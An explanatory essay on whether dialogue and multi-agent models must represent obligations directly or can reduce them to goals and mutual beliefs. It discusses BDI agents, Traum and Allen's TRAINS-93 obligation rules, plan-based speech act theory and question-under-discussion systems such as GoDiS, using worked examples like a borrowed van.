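# Must obligations be represented directly in models of dialogue and multi-agent cooperation, or do they reduce to goals and mutual beliefs?

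## What is in dispute, and what would count as a reduction?

Researchers in artificial intelligence, linguistics and philosophy model how agents, meaning people or programs that choose their actions, talk and work together. Most of these models explain what an agent does by its beliefs, goals and intentions, and explain cooperation by adding what the agents believe about one another. Since the early 1990s, some researchers have objected that these models leave out what agents owe each other. People answer strangers' questions, keep appointments they regret making and return borrowed things on time, often without wanting to. The dispute is over whether a model must represent such obligations separately, or whether they are shorthand for some combination of goals and beliefs.

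### The vocabulary

A belief is something an agent takes to be true. Ann, for example, believes that it is raining. A goal is a state of affairs an agent wants to bring about, such as getting home dry. An intention is a goal or action that an agent has settled on and keeps pursuing until she achieves it, judges it impossible or loses her reason for it. Ann intends to take the four o'clock bus, so she stops looking up trains.

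Programmers have built these notions into software as BDI agents, for belief, desire and intention. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, illustrate the design with an air traffic system. Its beliefs include the latest wind readings, which it has to store because no single reading gives the whole picture. Its desires are its objectives (land one aircraft at 19:00, land another at 19:01, keep the runway busy), which may conflict. Its intentions are the course of action it chose last. It stores that choice because choosing again after every change in the wind would take too long, but it must sometimes reconsider to avoid following an outdated plan. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, applies the same scheme to present-day generative agents, mapping beliefs onto the agent's memory, desires onto its goals and constraints, and intentions onto its active plans and tool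 calls. This mapping groups compliance rules with goals and has no separate place for what the agent owes to a particular person. Rao and Georgeff argued that the three attitudes are necessary, but did not claim that they are sufficient, which they knew some researchers doubted.

Mutual belief takes more explaining. In the example that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, yet each may think she is the only one who knows. Then a student says it aloud. Now each knows that the others know, knows that the others know that she knows, and so on without end. Mutual belief is the situation after the announcement, with belief in place of knowledge, so a group can mutually believe something false. (Usage varies: the Encyclopedia reserves "mutual knowledge" for the situation before the announcement.)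 Traum, in *Speech Acts for Dialogue Agents*, reviews several ways of writing this down. The most direct is an endless conjunction. For Ann, Ben and a proposition p:

Ann believes p, and Ben believes p, and Ann believes that Ben believes p, and Ben believes that Ann believes p, and …

Another definition replaces the endless list with a loop, so that Ann and Ben mutually believe p when each believes both p and that they mutually believe p. No program can store an endless list, and Traum reports that some systems keep mutual beliefs in a separate compartment.

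A norm is a group's general rule about what its members must, may or must not do, such as the rule that borrowers return library books. An obligation is what a particular agent must do under a norm, promise or agreement, whether or not she wants to. For example, Ann must return this book on Friday. A sanction is a penalty that others impose for a violation, such as the fine if Ann keeps the book.

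Traum and Allen (1994), in *Discourse Obligations in Dialogue Processing*, define obligation relative to a set R of rules of behaviour. An action is obligatory if R logically implies that it occurs, forbidden if R implies that it does not, and otherwise neither. One of their rules requires whoever promises an action to achieve it, so if Ann promises an action, she is obliged to achieve it. The derivation does not use her goals, so changing them cannot alter the result. The obligation does not guarantee that she acts. Traum and Allen reject designs in which agents cannot break the rules, and they hold that others can call a violator to account.

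It is less clear whose rules belong in R. Traum and Allen let each agent have its own set and do not require the sets to agree. That suits a program taking part in a conversation, but it fits promises less well. If Ann's own rules happened to omit promise-keeping, the derivation would yield no obligation, yet the person she had promised would still seem to have a claim on her.

### The van

Suppose Ann borrows Ben's van one morning and promises to return it by six. At three, a customer offers her a removal job that pays better than the work she had planned but needs the van until nine. She rings Ben to ask for more time but cannot reach him. What must a model contain to imply that Ann still owes Ben the van at six?

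If Ben had answered the phone, he could have agreed to nine o'clock, and there would be no dispute. He didn't, so the only relevant change is in what Ann wants. She has also already benefited from Ben's side of the arrangement, which puts her in the position of Hobbes's "Foole", who thinks it irrational to honour an agreement once the other party has performed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on common knowledge pairs the Foole with Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. The farmer with the later harvest reasons that her neighbour will not help her once his own corn is in, because he will have nothing more to gain from her. So she does not help him either, and both lose part of their crop. The farmers fail to cooperate because they understand each other's goals, so mutual beliefs about goals do not automatically give people a reason to keep their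 word.

At noon, a model made of goals and beliefs seems adequate for the van. Ann intends to return it, Ben expects her to, and each believes that the other believes this. Suppose that by half past three Ann has decided to take the job. She no longer intends to be back by six, and there is no longer a mutual belief that she will be, because only Ben still believes it. Ben still wants his van and expects it back, while Ann remembers promising and may worry about how he will react. Anyone who wants to reduce Ann's obligation to goals and beliefs has to construct it from these remaining attitudes.

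### Three claims that go under one name

"Obligations reduce to goals and beliefs" can mean at least three things, and people on both sides slide between them.

The definitional claim is that "Ann owes Ben the van by six" means no more than some longer statement about goals, beliefs and expectations. Anyone who makes this claim must produce the longer statement. It must be true whenever Ann owes the van and false whenever she does not, including at half past three, and it must contain no hidden obligation. "Ben believes that Ann ought to return the van" fails the last condition, because although it describes a belief, understanding it requires already knowing what "ought" means. Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, takes promising to be communicating the intention of hereby undertaking an obligation. If that is right, even the report that Ann promised uses the notion of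 obligation.

Traum and Allen reject the definitional claim with the example of a child who has to apologise for hitting her younger brother but does not want to. The example rules out defining obligations in terms of the child's own goals, but a reductionist can still define them in terms of her parents' goals, or of what they will do if she refuses. Traum and Allen also deny that obligations are simply expectations, because there is often nothing wrong with doing the unexpected. Ben may expect Ann to turn up with a coffee, but she does him no wrong by arriving without one. A definition based on expectations therefore has to specify which expectations are obligations.

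The explanatory claim is that beliefs, goals and intentions are enough to explain what Ann does, whatever she actually owes. If she turns the job down and drives back, she does so because she believes she has to, or because she wants to stay on good terms with Ben. If she has forgotten the promise, she still owes Ben the van, but the obligation explains nothing she does. Someone can therefore hold that obligations are real and indefinable while accepting that they affect what people do only through their beliefs. Traum and Allen come close to this view in a parenthesis, where they write that obligations, "or at least beliefs that the agent has obligations", enter into an agent's reasoning.

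That concession helps the reductionist less than it seems to, because if a belief about an obligation moves Ann, a modeller who leaves obligations out of the model's world must still include the concept in her beliefs. A full explanatory reduction would have to explain her drive back through beliefs that don't involve obligation, such as beliefs about Ben's temper or her chances of borrowing the van again.

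The third claim, an engineering one, is that a working system needs no separate record of obligations. If Ann were a booking program for a fleet of vehicles, its programmer could enter "van at Ben's by six" as a goal, give it top priority and block its removal until Ben confirms receipt or cancels. On an ordinary day, the program would get the van back to Ben without any entry marked "obligation". The engineering claim could be true even if obligations are indefinable.

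The opposite combination is also coherent. Someone could define Ann's debt in terms of goals and beliefs and still want the program to store it as a debt. Mutual belief and intention are already treated this way. On the endless-conjunction account, mutual belief consists entirely of individual beliefs, yet programmers still store it separately. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, analyse intention as a goal that the agent drops only under stated conditions, yet a BDI agent stores its intentions separately because working them out afresh takes too much computation.

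A separate record of obligations is useful when an agent fails to meet one. At seven o'clock the van is across town, full of somebody's furniture. A list of Ann's current goals shows only that she is pursuing what she wants. Her old top-priority goal doesn't help either, because returning the van by six is now impossible and an agent drops goals it knows to be impossible. But if the program also keeps a list of obligations, it can use the overdue entry to derive a call to Ben, an apology or an offer to share the fee.

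Allwood, Traum and Jokinen (2000), in *Cooperation, dialogue and ethics*, argue largely on this engineering ground. They say that a leading theory of collaboration offers no way to weigh an agent's desires against its obligations, and they expect a more direct representation to give a more straightforward account. They also grant that obligations could in principle be added to that theory. These would be good reasons for keeping a record of obligations even if someone successfully defined them in terms of goals and mutual beliefs.

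### How a goal ends and how an obligation ends

The argument against reduction leans heavily on persistence. A goal belongs to the agent who has it, and she can drop it. Intentions are more stubborn, and Rao and Georgeff distinguish agents by how stubborn they are. An open-minded agent gives up an intention when her beliefs or her desires change. A single-minded agent gives it up only when her beliefs change, for instance when she comes to think the thing impossible. A blindly committed agent refuses any change of belief or desire that conflicts with the intention. Applied to the van, with the obligation alongside:

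| What Ann has | Does the better-paid job end it? | Does a message from Ben, "keep it till Monday", end it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intention, open-minded | Yes, if she now prefers the job | Only if it changes what she believes or wants |
| Intention, single-minded | No | Only if it changes a belief on which the intention rests |
| Intention, blindly committed | No | No |
| Obligation from the promise | No | Yes, as regards the six o'clock deadline |

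If Ann intends firmly enough to return the van by six, she will return it just as she would if she were respecting an obligation, so an observer who watches only that afternoon cannot tell the two apart. They differ because Ann's intention depends on what she believes, while her obligation depends on what has actually happened and on whether Ben releases her. If she wrongly thinks that her brother has already driven the van back, she sensibly stops intending to do it, but she still owes Ben the van. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that the person who receives a promise gains a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over the promisor's will in that one matter. T. M. Scanlon's principle of fidelity, which the same entry sets out, includes the power of release, since the promisor must perform "unless B [the promisee]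 consents to X's not being done".

The reductionist has a decent reply, because Cohen and Levesque allow an agent to hold a goal relative to a condition, which here can be that Ben has not released Ann. Her intention then survives the better offer and ends when Ben's message arrives, as the obligation does. But if she abandons the intention anyway, nothing in a model of her goals shows that she still owes Ben anything. Traum likewise argues that any member of a team can drop its intentions at any time, but "the obligations will remain until the agent is released", and he thinks this is what leads a departing member to tell the others. He finds it hard to see what else, in practice, would hold an agent to its commitments once its own goals diverge. The reductionist can still look for the obligation in Ben's attitudes, or in those of the people around them both, but not in Ann's goals alone.

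An obligation normally ends only when the agent meets it or the other party releases her, but there are exceptions. Pruss (2015) imagines a manager who promises to fire an employee after one more inexcusable lateness; the promise would be pointless if the employee could waive it on the day. *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation* argues against the widespread view that nobody can release herself, and describes undertakings in which the person under the obligation keeps that power. Even there, she presumably has to use the power, and losing interest is not enough. Scanlon's principle also makes an exception for special justification, which might cover Ann if she needed the van to take an injured neighbour to hospital, though a better-paid job probably would not qualify.

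### The parties

On the reductive side, *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) formally defines a group's commitment to a common goal, now known as a joint persistent goal. Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus, in their theory of SharedPlans, likewise build collaboration out of individual intentions and mutual beliefs. Traum and Allen add obligations to a conversational program's goals and beliefs. Allwood and colleagues go further and include ethical consideration and trust in what they call ideal cooperation. Singh (1999) bases the meaning of messages between programs on social commitments, which are obligations that one agent owes another, because nobody can uniformly determine the beliefs and intentions of independently built agents. Among philosophers, Scanlon derives the duty to keep a promise from the expectations the promisor deliberately raised. Margaret Gilbert derives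 it from a joint commitment of the two parties, which in her view is not a sum of personal commitments.

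## Why do people answer questions they have no wish to answer?

Traum and Allen argued in 1994 that dialogue programs need obligations. They based their case on the observation that people nearly always respond to a question, whether with an answer, an admission of ignorance or a refusal. The plan-based account, which explains utterances by speakers' goals and by hearers recognising and adopting those goals, handles the answers well. James Allen had helped to develop that account, so the 1994 paper is partly a criticism of his own earlier work.

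### A question as a step in a plan

*Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts* (Cohen and Perrault, 1979) treats an utterance as an action like any other, which a speaker chooses for its effects. Planning programs of the time described each action by its preconditions, which must hold beforehand, and its effects, which hold afterwards. Walking out of a room has the precondition that the agent is in the room and the effect that she is outside it. Cohen and Perrault describe requesting and informing in the same way, except that the effects are changes in what people believe.

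Suppose a program wants to know where Mary is and believes that Joe knows. It plans backwards from what it wants:

1. To learn where Mary is, the program needs Joe to convince it of her whereabouts.
2. Joe can do that by informing the program, which will then know where he thinks she is.
3. Joe can inform it only if he knows where Mary is, which the program already believes, and only if he wants to.
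4. Joe will want to if he believes that the program wants him to.
5. He will believe that if the program makes a request.

So the program asks, "Where is Mary?" On this analysis, a question is a request to inform. To plan this one, the program has to represent that Joe knows where Mary is, even though the program doesn't know. It can do this by believing "There is a place such that Joe believes Mary is there," which is true only if Joe is worth asking. The program can believe this without being able to name the place. Believing "Joe believes that there is a place where Mary is" wouldn't be enough, because that could be true even if Joe had no idea where to look.

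Most of the difficulty is in step 4. In Cohen and Perrault's model, a request itself only makes the hearer believe that the speaker wants the action, so a request she refuses is still a request. They added a separate step, CAUSE-TO-WANT, to get from that belief to action. In this step, a hearer who believes that the speaker wants something done, and that she is able to do it, comes to want to do it. They admit that this "trivializes" the process of getting someone to want something. Traum's *Conversational Agency* reproduces a later version by Allen, from 1983, in which the request itself makes the hearer want to act, without a separate step.

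Perrault and Allen, in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, describe the same exchange from the hearer's side. The hearer notices an action and infers its purpose, using rules such as that a speaker who wants to do something plausibly wants its effects. A helpful hearer then adopts the speaker's goal and tries to achieve it. In their example, a customer asks a store clerk, "Where are the steaks?", and the clerk replies, "How many do you want?" The clerk has inferred that the customer wants steaks and has decided to get them. The same inferences cover indirect questions. "Can you tell me the secret?" is literally about an ability, but a hearer who infers the speaker's goal may simply tell the secret. Perrault and Allen tested the recognition rules in a program that simulated an information clerk at a railway station. Traum says that Allen and Perrault also used this logic to explain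 unrequested help, such as warning someone about an obstacle in their plan.

The hearer, then, recognises a goal, adopts it, plans and answers. The adoption step rests on an explicit assumption that the hearer is cooperative. Cohen and Perrault limited themselves to conversations such as those between people cooperating on a task. Like Perrault and Allen, they say that they leave obligations out, and they add that modelling promises would take a better understanding of obligation. The claim that obligations reduce to goals arises only when someone takes a theory of cooperative talk as the whole explanation of why people reply.

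### Hearers who do not fit

A stranger stops Ann in the street and asks her the time. They have never met, so it is hard to argue that they have a joint intention or a shared plan, and she may not care whether he is late. Traum and Allen observe that people in her position typically respond anyway. This is a weak objection to goal-based theories in general, since telling the time takes almost no effort and Ann may like being helpful, but it is a better objection to theories that require the two to be already engaged in something together.

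Now suppose Ann has no watch. If she adopts the goal of telling the stranger the time, she cannot plan how to achieve it, and the account as stated gives her no reason to speak. In practice she says she doesn't know. A defender can repair this by having her adopt the goal behind the question, which is for the stranger to find out the time. Saying she doesn't know helps him because he can stop waiting and ask someone else.

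The repair works only for hearers who want to help. Traum and Allen describe a politician at a press conference who wants to keep the answer from the questioner. That goal explains why she doesn't give the answer, but, they ask, "what is it that inspires the agent to respond at all?" She might respond because she wants votes and silence would look bad. But silence looks bad largely because the audience thinks that someone who is asked a question ought to say something, so this explanation only moves the obligation from the politician's motives to her audience's beliefs.

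The example of the child made to apologise to her brother is evidence against defining obligations by the agent's own goals, but it does not show why people comply, since she might apologise only to be allowed to leave the room. Traum, in *A Reactive-Deliberative Model of Dialogue Agency*, credits Dignum and van Linder with the point that authority can also matter in imposing obligations. This fits the example, where the parents' authority makes the apology compulsory, whatever the brother wants.

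Another of Traum's arguments isolates obligation better than any of these examples. He distinguishes helpfully acting on a wish one has discovered from doing what somebody has requested. Suppose Ann overhears a man muttering that he would like to know the time. She now has the same belief about his wants as if he had asked her. If she walks on in silence, she is at worst unhelpful, but if he had asked, she would be rude. Cohen and Perrault similarly noticed that a speaker who has said "I want you to do X" can later claim to have only reported a wish, which a speaker who made a request cannot easily do. They tried to explain the difference by the plan that the speaker intends the hearer to recognise. This separates the two cases, but it does not explain why recognising such a plan should make silence rude.

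These cases are all invented, and the closest thing to a count comes from cooperative conversations. Traum reports that in a collection of task-oriented dialogues, only 2–5% of changes of speaker began with material unrelated to the previous turn. People do respond to one another, but these speakers also shared a task, so either explanation would account for the figure. Telling the two apart would require counts from conversations in which one party would rather not help, such as interrogations or hostile interviews.

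### Why not a goal or an expectation?

A designer could build in cooperation by making every hearer automatically adopt every speaker's goals. Traum and Allen object that such an agent cannot reason about breaking this rule, even when cooperating would conflict with its own goals. Other researchers had modelled conversation as dialogue games, in which a question opens a game that allows only certain next moves. This explains why replies fit questions, but the players must still recognise each other's intention to play.

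The most serious rival account that Traum and Allen discuss comes from Airenti, Bara and Colombetti, who in 1993 separated the conversation game from the task game. This separation allows the politician to cooperate in the conversation while opposing the questioner on the substance. Traum and Allen object that it doesn't explain which goals motivate conversational cooperation. In their own account, people learn as children to respond to questions, and the habit becomes "instilled in the agent". But upbringing could just as well instil a standing goal of cooperating in conversation. If it did, the two theories would differ mainly over what happens when somebody drops that goal. She would have changed her mind under both theories, but she would also have broken a rule under Traum and Allen's.

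Traum and Allen argue that an expectation helps a hearer interpret what comes next but does not give anyone a sufficient motive to do it. This argument works against expectations understood as predictions. In a footnote, though, they discuss work by Susan McRoy, who took expectations from utterances that commonly come in pairs, such as question and answer. They accept that these expectations correspond to social norms and impose "the same notion of accountability" as obligations. So their argument does not apply to an expectation that entitles people to complain when someone fails to meet it. It is harder to say whether such an expectation is just an obligation under another name.

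They propose instead that, in an agent's reasoning, beliefs determine which actions are possible and likely to succeed, desires determine which are worth doing, and obligations determine which are permissible. The politician must then find something to say that counts as a response but reveals nothing.

### Inside TRAINS-93

Traum and Allen built this idea into TRAINS-93, a University of Rochester program that helps a user plan rail freight through conversation. Its dialogue manager, which decides what to say and when, creates obligations from a short list of rules. The table below combines those rules with some additions from Traum's later papers.

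| Event | Who is obliged | Obligation |
|---|---|---|
| A promises an action, or accepts a request or suggestion | A | Achieve the action |
| A requests an action | B | Accept or reject the request, and tell A which |
| A asks a yes–no question | B | Say whether it is so |
| A asks a "what", "where" or "when" question | B | Supply the missing item |
| B cannot understand what A said, or thinks it defective | B | Repair it |
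| A starts a new contribution | B | Acknowledge it |
| A asks B for a repair or an acknowledgement | B | Provide it |

Whenever the program decides that someone has performed one of these acts, it looks up the matching rule and adds the obligation. It doesn't need to work out why the user asked, but it must still identify which act the user performed, and this requires some of the reasoning that the rules were meant to avoid. For example, if the program takes "Can you tell me the secret?" as a plain yes–no question, "yes" is a complete reply. Traum and Allen accept that some complex conversations may need full intention recognition, but say that everyday ones typically do not.

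The rules are also stricter than the examples that motivate them. In their discussion of the politician, Traum and Allen say that a question creates an obligation to *respond*, which an evasion can satisfy, but the rule in the program requires the hearer to *answer*. A politician who talks about something else therefore meets the obligation they describe but breaks the program's rule. Their rule for requests, which lets the hearer refuse as long as she says so, suits the politician better.

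The program keeps two stacks of pending discourse obligations, one for itself and one for the user. A stack is a list in which the newest item comes off first, and Traum and Allen chose it because people generally have to deal with the latest question before returning to earlier ones. In deciding what to do, the program works down a fixed order of priorities:

1. Discourse obligations from the rules.
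2. A weak obligation not to interrupt while the user has the turn.
3. Things it already intends to say.
4. A weak obligation to ground what has passed, which means making sure that both sides take it as understood.
5. Proposals that one side has made and the other has not yet accepted.
6. Its own high-level goals, such as finishing the plan.

The control loop checks these in order, does the first thing that needs doing, and starts again. If the program has the turn and nothing needs doing, it hands the turn back or tries to end the conversation. If nobody has the turn, or the user pauses for long enough, it takes the turn. Meanwhile, other parts of the program keep updating the record of the conversation, so the situation may have changed by the next pass. Because the obligation check comes first, the program can work out a reply while the user is still talking. It usually waits for its turn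 to deliver the reply, but it tries to break in with repairs.

In Traum and Allen's example dialogue, the user opens by saying they had better ship a boxcar of oranges to Bath by 8 a.m. The program classifies this as both a statement and a suggestion about what the two should plan. Neither is in its list of rules, so its stack stays empty. The user has given up the turn and no reply is ready, so the program moves to priority 4 and selects an acknowledgement. The suggestion has not yet been accepted, so priority 5 applies, and the program selects an acceptance. On the next pass, it expresses both the acknowledgement and the acceptance with a single "Okay." No discourse obligation from the first priority played a part in this reply.

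The user next says that they need to get a boxcar to Corning, and that there are oranges there. The program stays silent because the user keeps the turn. Then the user adds, "Right?", which hands over the turn and puts an obligation to check the claim about the oranges on the program's stack. At priority 1 the program consults its database, finds that the claim is true, and forms an intention to say so. It then removes the obligation from the stack, and on the next pass it says, "Right." In Traum's shorter example, the user asks whether there is a boxcar at Corning. The database contains none, and the same steps produce "No there isn't".

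Near the end, the user has laid out the route (engine E1 from Avon to Dansville for the boxcar, to Corning for the oranges, then to Bath) and asks, "How does that sound?" The program treats this as a request for an evaluation. Its planning component searches the route for problems and missing parts and finds none, so the program says, "That's no problem." Once the user agrees, it sends the plan to be carried out.

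If the user had instead handed the turn back after the first "Okay", the program would have found no obligations, intended utterances or open proposals. It would then have turned to its own goals, worked out that the boxcar needs an engine and suggested one. Traum and Allen count this as an advantage of storing obligations and goals separately, because the program can follow the user when it has obligations to meet and take the lead when it has none.

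The trace also shows that a hearer who never acknowledges a request never owes a reply, because the obligation to address the request comes into force only when the program decides to acknowledge it. Passers-by do something similar when they pretend not to have heard a fundraiser. In the 1994 version, only the weak obligation at priority 4 guards against this. A rule in Traum's later list guards against it more firmly by obliging the hearer to acknowledge each new contribution.

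### How far the program supports the claim

Traum and Allen say that obligations allow a much simpler implementation than a strong plan-based approach does. They may well be right, because looking up a rule is simpler than reconstructing someone's plan. But their evidence is a program that works on a slightly simplified version of one conversation between two people, and an argument about how a plan-based system would have to work. They did not build such a system and run it on the same dialogues, and they do not report computing times or the number of rules or failed exchanges.

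The conversation is also friendly. The program has the goal of getting the oranges to Bath, so a program that simply adopted the user's goals would say "Right" at the same points. Traum explains that obligations come first because TRAINS is "very cooperative" and generally lets the user lead. Ranking obligations first is therefore itself a way of making this program helpful. Traum and Allen expect the same design to cope with the reluctant hearers who motivated the theory, by rejecting proposals and refusing to answer questions, but no such hearer appears in the orange dialogue, so it does not test this.

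The loop may not handle the politician's case without changes. She must meet an obligation and protect a goal with the same sentence. An agent following the loop considers its goals only after dealing with every pending obligation, so it would already intend to answer before it considered what she wanted to hide. Traum concedes that the strict order is "too severe in general", since some goals should outrank some obligations. Traum and Allen acknowledge that their approach creates the separate problem of how an agent should weigh the two.

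Someone who thinks that goals are enough can also point to what happens on the stack. The program deletes the obligation once it intends to reply, so until it speaks, only the intention drives it. One could therefore remove the stack and write rules that lead straight from a question to an intention to reply, and the orange dialogue would be the same. The two designs could differ if the program abandoned the intention before speaking. Traum and Allen specify that the obligation then goes back on the stack if it is still current, which requires some record of why the program intended to speak. A note attached to the intention, "because the user asked", might be enough. Neither the loop nor the examples include what a person might do after failing to reply, such as apologising, so the program makes little use of the part of obligation that is hardest to derive from goals.

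Each agent follows its own rules, so the program replies to "Right?" without any belief about whether the user shares them. If people reply the same way, the obligation that moves Ann to answer the stranger cannot consist of anything the two of them mutually believe. But the reductionist can reply that a private rule, learned in childhood and applied without reference to anyone else, looks much like a habit or a standing goal. The rule becomes clearly different when the stranger can hold Ann to it, which requires his rules to overlap with hers. Traum and Allen do say that conversation depends on the rules being compatible enough. Traum later treated obligations as basic in his own theory, but he called it "a big issue" whether such social attitudes can be composed from individual ones.

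### The plan-based reply

Almost forty years after his paper with Perrault, Philip Cohen restated the plan-based view in *Back to the Future for Dialogue Research* (Cohen, 2018). He was arguing mainly against the chatbots and form-filling booking systems of the day, but one example in the paper also shows what a theory of obligations leaves out. A user asks where the film *Dunkirk* is playing. The system replies that it is at the Roxy at 7:30 but sold out, adds that another cinema has tickets for the next day, and offers to buy them. Under the rules in TRAINS-93, "at the Roxy" would have fully met the obligation. The system produces the rest of the reply by working out that the user wants to see the film and noticing that the plan will fail.

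Traum and Allen need not disagree, since they say that obligations augment the plan-based model rather than replace it. On that view, obligations explain why people say anything at all, and plans explain why what they say is useful. But Cohen's defence of goal adoption makes this division less clear. He writes that people learn to be helpful very young and that others "strongly" expect them to collaborate. He adds that someone who knew the showing was sold out and kept quiet would count as uncooperative. If this expectation is only a prediction, the moviegoer has no grounds for complaint when it fails. If it is a demand, then people adopt each other's goals partly because they owe each other help, so the assumption of goal adoption that Traum and Allen attacked itself rests on an obligation.

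Another of Cohen's examples challenges the rules. A restaurant-booking system asks when the user would like to eat, and the user asks for the earliest time available. The system offers six o'clock, the user says that is too early, the system suggests seven, and the user says "OK". Two stacks can represent this, with the user's obligation staying on one while the system deals with its own on the other. But the program also needs a way to recognize that "OK", said in response to a suggestion, has answered the original question. Cohen's criterion is that any exchange suffices if it ends with the system knowing when the user wants to eat. That criterion refers to the goal behind the question, which a rule that only matches questions with answers would not capture.

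Cohen lists permissions and obligations, along with beliefs, desires, goals and intentions, among the mental and social states of people that a dialogue system should reason about. This supports the critics less than it first appears to, because a system can reason about other people's obligations without having any itself. A travel assistant, for example, might have to reason about its user's obligation to be at a meeting by nine. When Cohen describes his own research programme at the end, he names only beliefs, goals and intentions as the mental states his system will reason about, and he does not say whether obligations need to be represented separately.

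A plan-based theorist's simplest option is to give every agent a standing goal of responding to questions. This explains why Ann responds whether or not she has a watch, and why the politician responds too, since she can pursue that goal and her goal of secrecy together. It does not explain what obligations are, or why the questioner may complain if the agent gives up the goal. But it produces the reply as well as Traum and Allen's rule does. A designer who wanted only the reply might leave out both the obligation and the goal, and just record that a question is unanswered.

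## Is it enough to record that a question is still open?

Some dialogue programs keep a list of the questions that speakers have raised but not settled, and consult it to choose what to say next. The idea comes from the linguist Jonathan Ginzburg, who models a conversation as a game with a shared scoreboard. *Non-Sentential Utterances in Dialogue* (2015) describes two lists on this scoreboard, QUD (short for "questions under discussion") and Facts. When someone asks a question, it goes onto QUD. When the speakers accept an answer, the question comes off QUD and the settled issue goes into Facts.

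Larsson, Cooper and colleagues (2000) built a version of this scoreboard into GoDiS, an experimental program that acts as a travel agent, described in *Information states and dialogue move engines*. GoDiS keeps open questions in a stack. Update rules change the record whenever somebody speaks, and selection rules pick the program's next move. *Combining Information State Update, Harel Statecharts and LLMs* (Maraev, Berman and Larsson, 2025) still uses this approach and gives a simple pair of rules as an example. Asking a question puts it on the stack. If a question is on the stack and the program knows an answer, it may give that answer. Neither rule mentions what the asker wants or what the hearer owes.

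Larsson and colleagues wanted to avoid the complexity of general planning, so GoDiS uses ready-made lists of things to find out instead of working out a customer's plan from scratch. When a customer types "flights to paris", no question is open, so the program looks for a list containing questions that those words would answer. It finds the list for trips, treats the customer as having said how and where she wants to travel, and asks where she will start from. The program is helpful without any general rule for adopting other people's goals, although whoever wrote the list had already worked out what travellers usually want.

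### One exchange in three records

The rival approach records obligations instead. Kreutel and Matheson, in Poesio and Traum's *Proceedings of GOTALOG 2000*, start from one of their earlier models, which contained only a history of the conversation and a stack of obligations, with no intentions. Matheson, Poesio and Traum, in *Modelling Grounding and Discourse Obligations Using Update Rules*, describe a more detailed version in a program that plans car journeys. There, a question creates two obligations for the hearer, to acknowledge it and to address it, whatever she intends. The table shows how all three sets of rules handle Kreutel and Matheson's simplest example.

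| Turn | Open questions (Larsson and colleagues) | Obligations (Kreutel and Matheson) | Obligations (Matheson and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: "Did you see Peter at the party?" | Whether Ben saw Peter | Ben must answer | Ben must acknowledge the question and address it |
| Ben: "Yes." | None | Ann must address Ben's statement; Ben must still answer | Ann must acknowledge the reply; Ben must still address the question |
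| Ann: "Ok." | None | None | None |

The records differ in substance only after "Yes". GoDiS removes the question immediately, optimistically assuming that Ann has understood and accepted the reply. Kreutel and Matheson wait for her "Ok", which accepts Ben's statement as true and then as an answer to her question. Matheson and colleagues wait for her to acknowledge the reply. But Ginzburg's version also keeps a question open until someone accepts an answer, so the records differ here in how cautiously they are updated, not in whether they contain obligations.

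Another of Kreutel and Matheson's examples shows why a program shouldn't delete a question as soon as someone replies to it. Ann says that Helen did not come to the party, and Ben asks how she knows. Ann says that Helen's car wasn't there. Ben says "Ok", but adds that Helen could have come by bicycle. Ann then says that she stayed until four in the morning and Helen never showed up, which satisfies Ben. He had accepted the remark about the car as true but not as an answer, so Ann had to try again. A program that had already deleted Ben's question would have to restore it. A program that keeps questions until someone resolves them handles this exchange as well as one that keeps obligations.

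In one respect, a list of open questions fits such cases better than an obligation does. Under Kreutel and Matheson's rules, Ann has to answer for as long as Ben remains unsatisfied. If he would accept only a signed statement from Helen, Ann would still owe him an answer no matter how much she told him. We can naturally say that the question is still open between them, but it would be odd to say that Ann is still failing in a duty.

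### What Larsson says about obligations

GoDiS still represents obligations in part. Besides the shared stack, it has a private agenda of what it will do next, which Larsson and colleagues say holds "short term goals or obligations". They write that when someone raises a question, the agent will normally put an action to respond on its agenda. Larsson describes the agenda the same way in *Issues Under Negotiation*. The agenda does not mark which entries are goals and which are obligations. A program that sells flights does not need the distinction, because it is never meant to withhold an answer. Larsson and colleagues left a detailed comparison with obligation-based systems, including one by Kreutel and Matheson, to future work.

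If GoDiS dropped "respond" from its agenda, the question would still be on the shared stack. Unlike Ann's goals in the case of the van, a question on the stack can therefore outlast an agent's change of mind. The stack does not record obligations, so persistence alone does not show that a dialogue model needs them. However, the stack also does not show who has to do something about the question. The program that Maraev and colleagues describe records the speaker of the latest utterance, but its stack contains only questions.

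### Silence, refusal and the right to ask

With two speakers, it is easy to work out who should answer an open question, because it is whoever did not ask it. Larger groups require more information. *Steps towards Multi-Party Dialogue Management* (2008), a Gothenburg thesis that extends Larsson's approach, distinguishes questions that each addressee must answer individually from questions that the addressees answer collectively. If Ben asks Ann and Carl whether they have eaten, Carl may still need to answer after Ann says "yes". If Ben asks them where the station is, an answer from either of them is enough.

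The thesis describes this as managing the participants' obligations, but an entry reading "Carl has not answered" would be enough to run the program. If Carl stays silent, the program can use the entry to determine whom to ask again. The entry gives Ben grounds for complaint only if a rule also requires people who hear a question to respond.

Refusals cause problems for both kinds of record. If Ben says "I don't want to talk about that", the pair of rules from Maraev and colleagues leaves the question on the stack, so a designer has to add another rule to remove it. The pair also provides no reply for a program that does not know the answer. Matheson and colleagues do better because they require the hearer only to address the question, and they count rejecting or negotiating as addressing it.

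Kreutel and Matheson deal with refusals by putting intentions back into their model. In their example, Ann claims that Jack and Helen will soon split up. When Ben asks how she knows, she says that Helen no longer loves Jack. Ben denies this, and Ann says she doesn't want to discuss it. Ben replies that she should then stop trying to make him think they will split up. In Kreutel and Matheson's analysis, Ann can convince Ben about the split only by defending her claim about Helen's feelings, so by refusing she gives up her original point. Ben's reply reminds her of this consequence and does not accuse her of breaking a rule of conversation. An example meant to show the strength of an obligation-driven model therefore depends on what Ann wants.

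Kreutel and Matheson also answer Guido Boella and colleagues, who had proposed that people reply to unwelcome questions because they want to avoid giving offence. Kreutel and Matheson object that this does not explain why people want to be polite. Their own account has a similar gap, because it defines cooperative speakers as those willing to act on their obligations but does not explain why anyone is willing.

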